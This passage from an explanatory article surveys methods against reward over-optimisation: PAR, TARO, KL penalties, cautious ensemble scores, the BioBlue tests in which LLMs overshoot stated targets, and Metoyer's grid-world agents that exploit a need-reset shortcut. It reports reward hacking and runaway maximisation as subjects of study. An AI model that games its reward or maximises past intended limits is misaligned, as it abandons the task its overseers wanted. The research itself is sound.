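Fu and colleagues propose Preference As Reward, or PAR, which drops the logarithm:

$$r_{\text{new}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}),$$

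where *r*<sub>ref</sub> is now the score of a reference answer to the same request. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the predicted chance that the new answer beats the reference answer. It can't fall below 0 or rise above 1. Engineers can average it over several reference answers, but one was enough for good results.

With the 150-word answer as the reference for both formulas, the rising score changes as follows:

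| Length in words | Original score | Log-sigmoid reward | PAR reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | −2.13 | 0.12 |
| 150 | 3 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 4 | −0.31 | 0.73 |
| 300 | 6 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 20 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

Going from 300 to 1,000 words adds 14 points to the original score but only about 0.05 to either transformed reward. With a KL penalty of weight τ = 1, optimising the original score would multiply the odds of the 1,000-word answer against the 300-word one by 1.2 million. Optimising either transformed reward would multiply them by about 1.05.

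Both transformations keep the answers in the same order, so best-of-*N* sampling would still choose the longest one every time. The problem can also return in reinforcement learning if the penalty is weak enough. With τ = 0.01, optimising the PAR reward multiplies the same odds by about 115.

Fu and colleagues tested these methods on a language model with 2 billion parameters. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and had another language model compare the results with the starting model. These are some of the win rates, adjusted for length:

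| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model | Average length compared with the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 times |
| Rescaled between lowest and highest so far | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 times |

Limiting the reward made a large difference in this experiment, but not every limit worked. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average gave a win rate of zero, possibly because the average rises with the policy's scores and raises the upper limit too.

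Fu and colleagues think much of PAR's improvement comes from steadier training of the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward. Very large rewards make that training harder. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, an algorithm that has no critic, which they take as support for their view. PAR's success therefore doesn't show that it captures what people want more accurately.

### A target taken from real examples

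Weng and colleagues' method for limiting the reward, target-anchored reward optimisation or TARO, sets the levelling-off point from real examples that have the desired attribute. If *R* is the raw score, *T* the target and η the width of the transition, the new reward is

$$B(R) = -\eta \ln\!\left(1 + e^{(T-R)/\eta}\right), \qquad \frac{dB}{dR} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{T-R}{\eta}\right).$$

The slope shows how much the system gains from a small further increase in the raw score:

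| Raw score | Slope |
|---|---|
| Five widths below the target | 0.99 |
| Two widths below | 0.88 |
| At the target | 0.50 |
| Two widths above | 0.12 |
| Five widths above | 0.01 |

With η = 1, this is the same formula as the log-sigmoid transformation. The important difference is that Weng and colleagues set the target at the 75th percentile of real positive examples' scores, so a quarter of real anime videos, for instance, score higher. They set η to about half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. An example at the 25th percentile is then about 2η below the target, where improvement is still rewarded at about 88% of the full rate.

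The target is within the range of the real examples, so the method gives little reward for exceeding them. A higher percentile would push the style further, and a lower one would make the reward level off sooner. But the usual strength of the style in real anime may not be right for someone who asks for a particular video.

The researchers tested TARO on anime videos with two training methods. VADER adjusts the generator by tracing how each change affects the reward, and Flow-GRPO compares groups of generated videos. Because the two methods used generators of different sizes, only comparisons within each method are fair.

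| Training | Average style | Style exceeded by 80% of videos | Video quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger generator, untrained | 59.3 | 43.4 | 3.88 |
| VADER | 69.5 | 56.7 | 3.91 |
| VADER with TARO | 68.7 | 54.3 | 4.00 |
| Smaller generator, untrained | 61.7 | 45.7 | 3.88 |
| Flow-GRPO | 67.2 | 51.0 | 3.95 |
| Flow-GRPO with TARO | 71.7 | 60.4 | 3.94 |

With VADER, TARO produced slightly weaker style but better videos, mostly because they matched the request more closely. With Flow-GRPO, it strengthened the style with almost no change in quality. TARO's reward may have strengthened the style, despite giving less incentive for excess, because it gives the system more reason to improve a weak video than a strong one. For example, two videos that both score exactly at the target earn a total of −1.4η, while a pair with one video three widths below the target and one three widths above earns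 −3.1η, although both pairs have the same average raw score. The largest gain with Flow-GRPO was among the weaker videos, which fits this explanation. The quality scores come from another model and cover one style, so people might judge the tradeoff differently.

The training algorithm can undo the levelling-off. GRPO normally divides each group's reward differences by their standard deviation. If every video in a group is well above the target, the transformed rewards are nearly equal, but dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the differences again. In a group of two, the better video gets +1 and the worse one −1 whether their rewards differ by 5 points or by 0.005. Weng and colleagues avoid this by using one shared scale for many groups. The same normalisation might help explain why PAR made less difference with GRPO.

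These transformations address continuation and limit how much a policy can gain from an attribute the reward model has credited by mistake. They do so by removing most of the reward for excess, without penalising it. TARO's reward is still slightly higher at ten widths above the target than at five, even if people find the result grotesque. If people want less beyond some point, the reward has to fall there, and that requires evidence that people reject the excess. Without that evidence, penalising every score above the target might punish real improvements.

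### Staying near the examples

Engineers can also use the KL penalty to restrain the policy without deciding how much of anything is enough. The penalty limits the harm when any of the four premises fails. In one of Fu and colleagues' experiments, making it ten times as strong lowered the reward model's score but raised the win rate. But in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's study, the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier.

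A KL penalty measures how much the probabilities of answers change, not how much detail or style the answers contain. A rare answer with an enormous mistaken reward can therefore become much more common with little penalty. Suppose its probability rises from one in a million under the reference policy to one in a hundred under the new policy. The divergence increases by only about 0.08, but if the mistaken reward is 10,000 points, the average reward increases by about 100. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that KL penalties can fail when very large errors are common enough.

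Penalties can also help with stability. For requests that named the desired look, Weng and colleagues used a penalty that kept the generator near an early stage of its new training. For requests that didn't, they used a stronger penalty that kept it near the original generator, and they gave no style reward. Someone who asked for an ordinary video was therefore less likely to get anime.

Another form of restraint is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. A cautious score might be

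$$r_{\text{cautious}} = \text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{standard deviation},$$

where a larger λ means more caution. Suppose three reward models have learned the rising, level and falling scores. All three give a 200-word answer 4 points. They give a 1,000-word answer 20, 4 and −12, which average 4 but have a standard deviation of 13. With λ = 1, the 200-word answer still scores 4, but the 1,000-word answer scores −9, so the system chooses the shorter one.

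A cautious score works only if the models give different scores. If three networks all learned to continue the same slope, each would give the 1,000-word answer 20 points, and the cautious score would also be 20. Fu and colleagues note that using several reward models reduces over-optimisation but can leave errors that the models share.

The main objection to both kinds of restraint is that they also block real improvements. Disagreement between reward models shows a lack of evidence about an answer, and an excellent new answer can be as unfamiliar as a terrible one. Suppose the reference policy would give an outstanding answer once in a billion attempts, and the reward model correctly scores it 10 points above the rest. With τ = 1, optimisation multiplies its odds by about 22,000, to only about one in 45,000. T-REX was able to beat its best demonstrations in many games because its reward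 applied to situations that no demonstration had reached.

The objection is strongest when people can't judge any new examples. If they can, engineers can ask them about an answer that causes disagreement before deciding whether to avoid it.

### Telling a system the target

A language model can read instructions, so one option is to tell it the right amount. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026), first released in 2025, tested this with two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model ran each task ten times, for 100 steps per run. At every step, it received the current amounts, its past actions and its rewards, then replied with one or two numbers.

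There were four tasks:

- Harvest a renewable resource without depleting it or varying the harvest too much.
- Keep one quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down.
- Keep two independent quantities near their targets.
- Divide up to ten units per step between two goals, each with diminishing returns.

In the second and third tasks, the model earned one point for each unit it consumed. If a quantity was more than ten units above or below the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of distance from the target.

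Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity, so they could handle the idea of a target. With two quantities, both models sometimes behaved sensibly for many steps and then raised one quantity far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps, but by the end one was 227 units too high. In another, it raised its consumption by five units at a time. At step 99 it consumed 325 units, which earned it 325 points but left the quantity 10,984 units above its target, for a penalty of about 110,000 points.

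In the task with diminishing returns, both models tended to put everything into one goal. Adding a sentence that recommended balance helped but didn't prevent every failure. In one run with this advice, GPT-4o mini first divided its ten units equally but soon gave all of them to the second goal. By the last step, ten more units of the first goal would have earned about 7.7 points, compared with 0.9 for the second, even before the penalty for imbalance.

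Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no overall failure rates. In their post with Datta Gupta, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, they explain that averages would hide failures that start at different steps or affect different goals. They say models usually don't recover once they begin to maximise, but it is hard to know how serious the problem is without a count of failures.

The cause is uncertain too. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have fallen back on maximising, but the models may also have imitated their own recent replies. The run that consumed 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 units looks very much like a model continuing a number pattern. The models were given a target and shown the penalties in the feedback, but they were also told to seek the best rewards and never plainly told that too much was as bad as too little. Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker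 than the leading models of late 2026. The results show that a stated target was not enough for these two, and researchers should repeat the test with newer models and clearer instructions.

### Bounded rewards that satisfy without the task

Some researchers propose building the limit into the goal itself, as the body does with hunger or temperature. Biologists call this homeostasis. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduced a set of test environments based on such goals. In a post, Pihlakas and colleagues argue that goals with an upper limit give a system less reason for extreme behaviour.

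Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether a limit also keeps a learning system on task. The agents moved through small grid worlds where they had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, they had three artificial needs: to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need *h* began at 0.5 and grew slowly, and the matching activity relieved it. The reward at each step was the fall in the total drive:

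$$D = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2, \qquad \text{reward}_t = D_t - D_{t+1}.$$

The sum of these rewards over an attempt is the starting drive minus the final drive, because the intermediate values cancel. The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and can't go below zero, so no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 in total from relieving needs.

Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. In the first task, 71 of 80 training runs succeeded without this action, but only 2 of 80 succeeded with it. In a second task, all 20 runs succeeded without the action and none of 20 succeeded with it.

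In the first task, the agents with the reset action earned about 0.7 points per attempt, nearly all of it from relieving their needs. They could have earned at least 1.46 with a good solution. The best strategy was to press reset once or twice and still reach the goal.

The agents' behaviour stayed close to random, and when needs grew at the slower rate, they pressed reset less often than random choice would have, so it would be misleading to call them addicted to the reset action. Metoyer suggests that near-random behaviour already earned most of the available relief, so the frequent small rewards obscured the rare reward for finishing. The experiments didn't test this explanation, but they do show that a limit can remove the incentive for excess without making the system learn the intended task.

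Some agents went to excess even without the reset action. When needs grew quickly in the first task, up to 18 of 20 runs ended with agents repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. This relieved one need while the other two stayed near their maximum, so the agents lost reward overall. The behavior didn't last in the second task. In the first task, it disappeared when Metoyer stopped rescaling the training signal within each batch, but then agents rewarded only for finishing never learned the task.

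A small penalty for each press solved the reset problem. Only 3 of 20 runs succeeded when the penalty was 0.01 points, but all 20 succeeded when it was 0.1 points. The need-based reward also helped when there was no reset action. All 20 runs succeeded with it, compared with 11 of 20 when agents had only the reward for finishing. But Metoyer could penalize the reset action because it was a known part of the experiment, whereas an engineer working on a real system would have to find the shortcut first.
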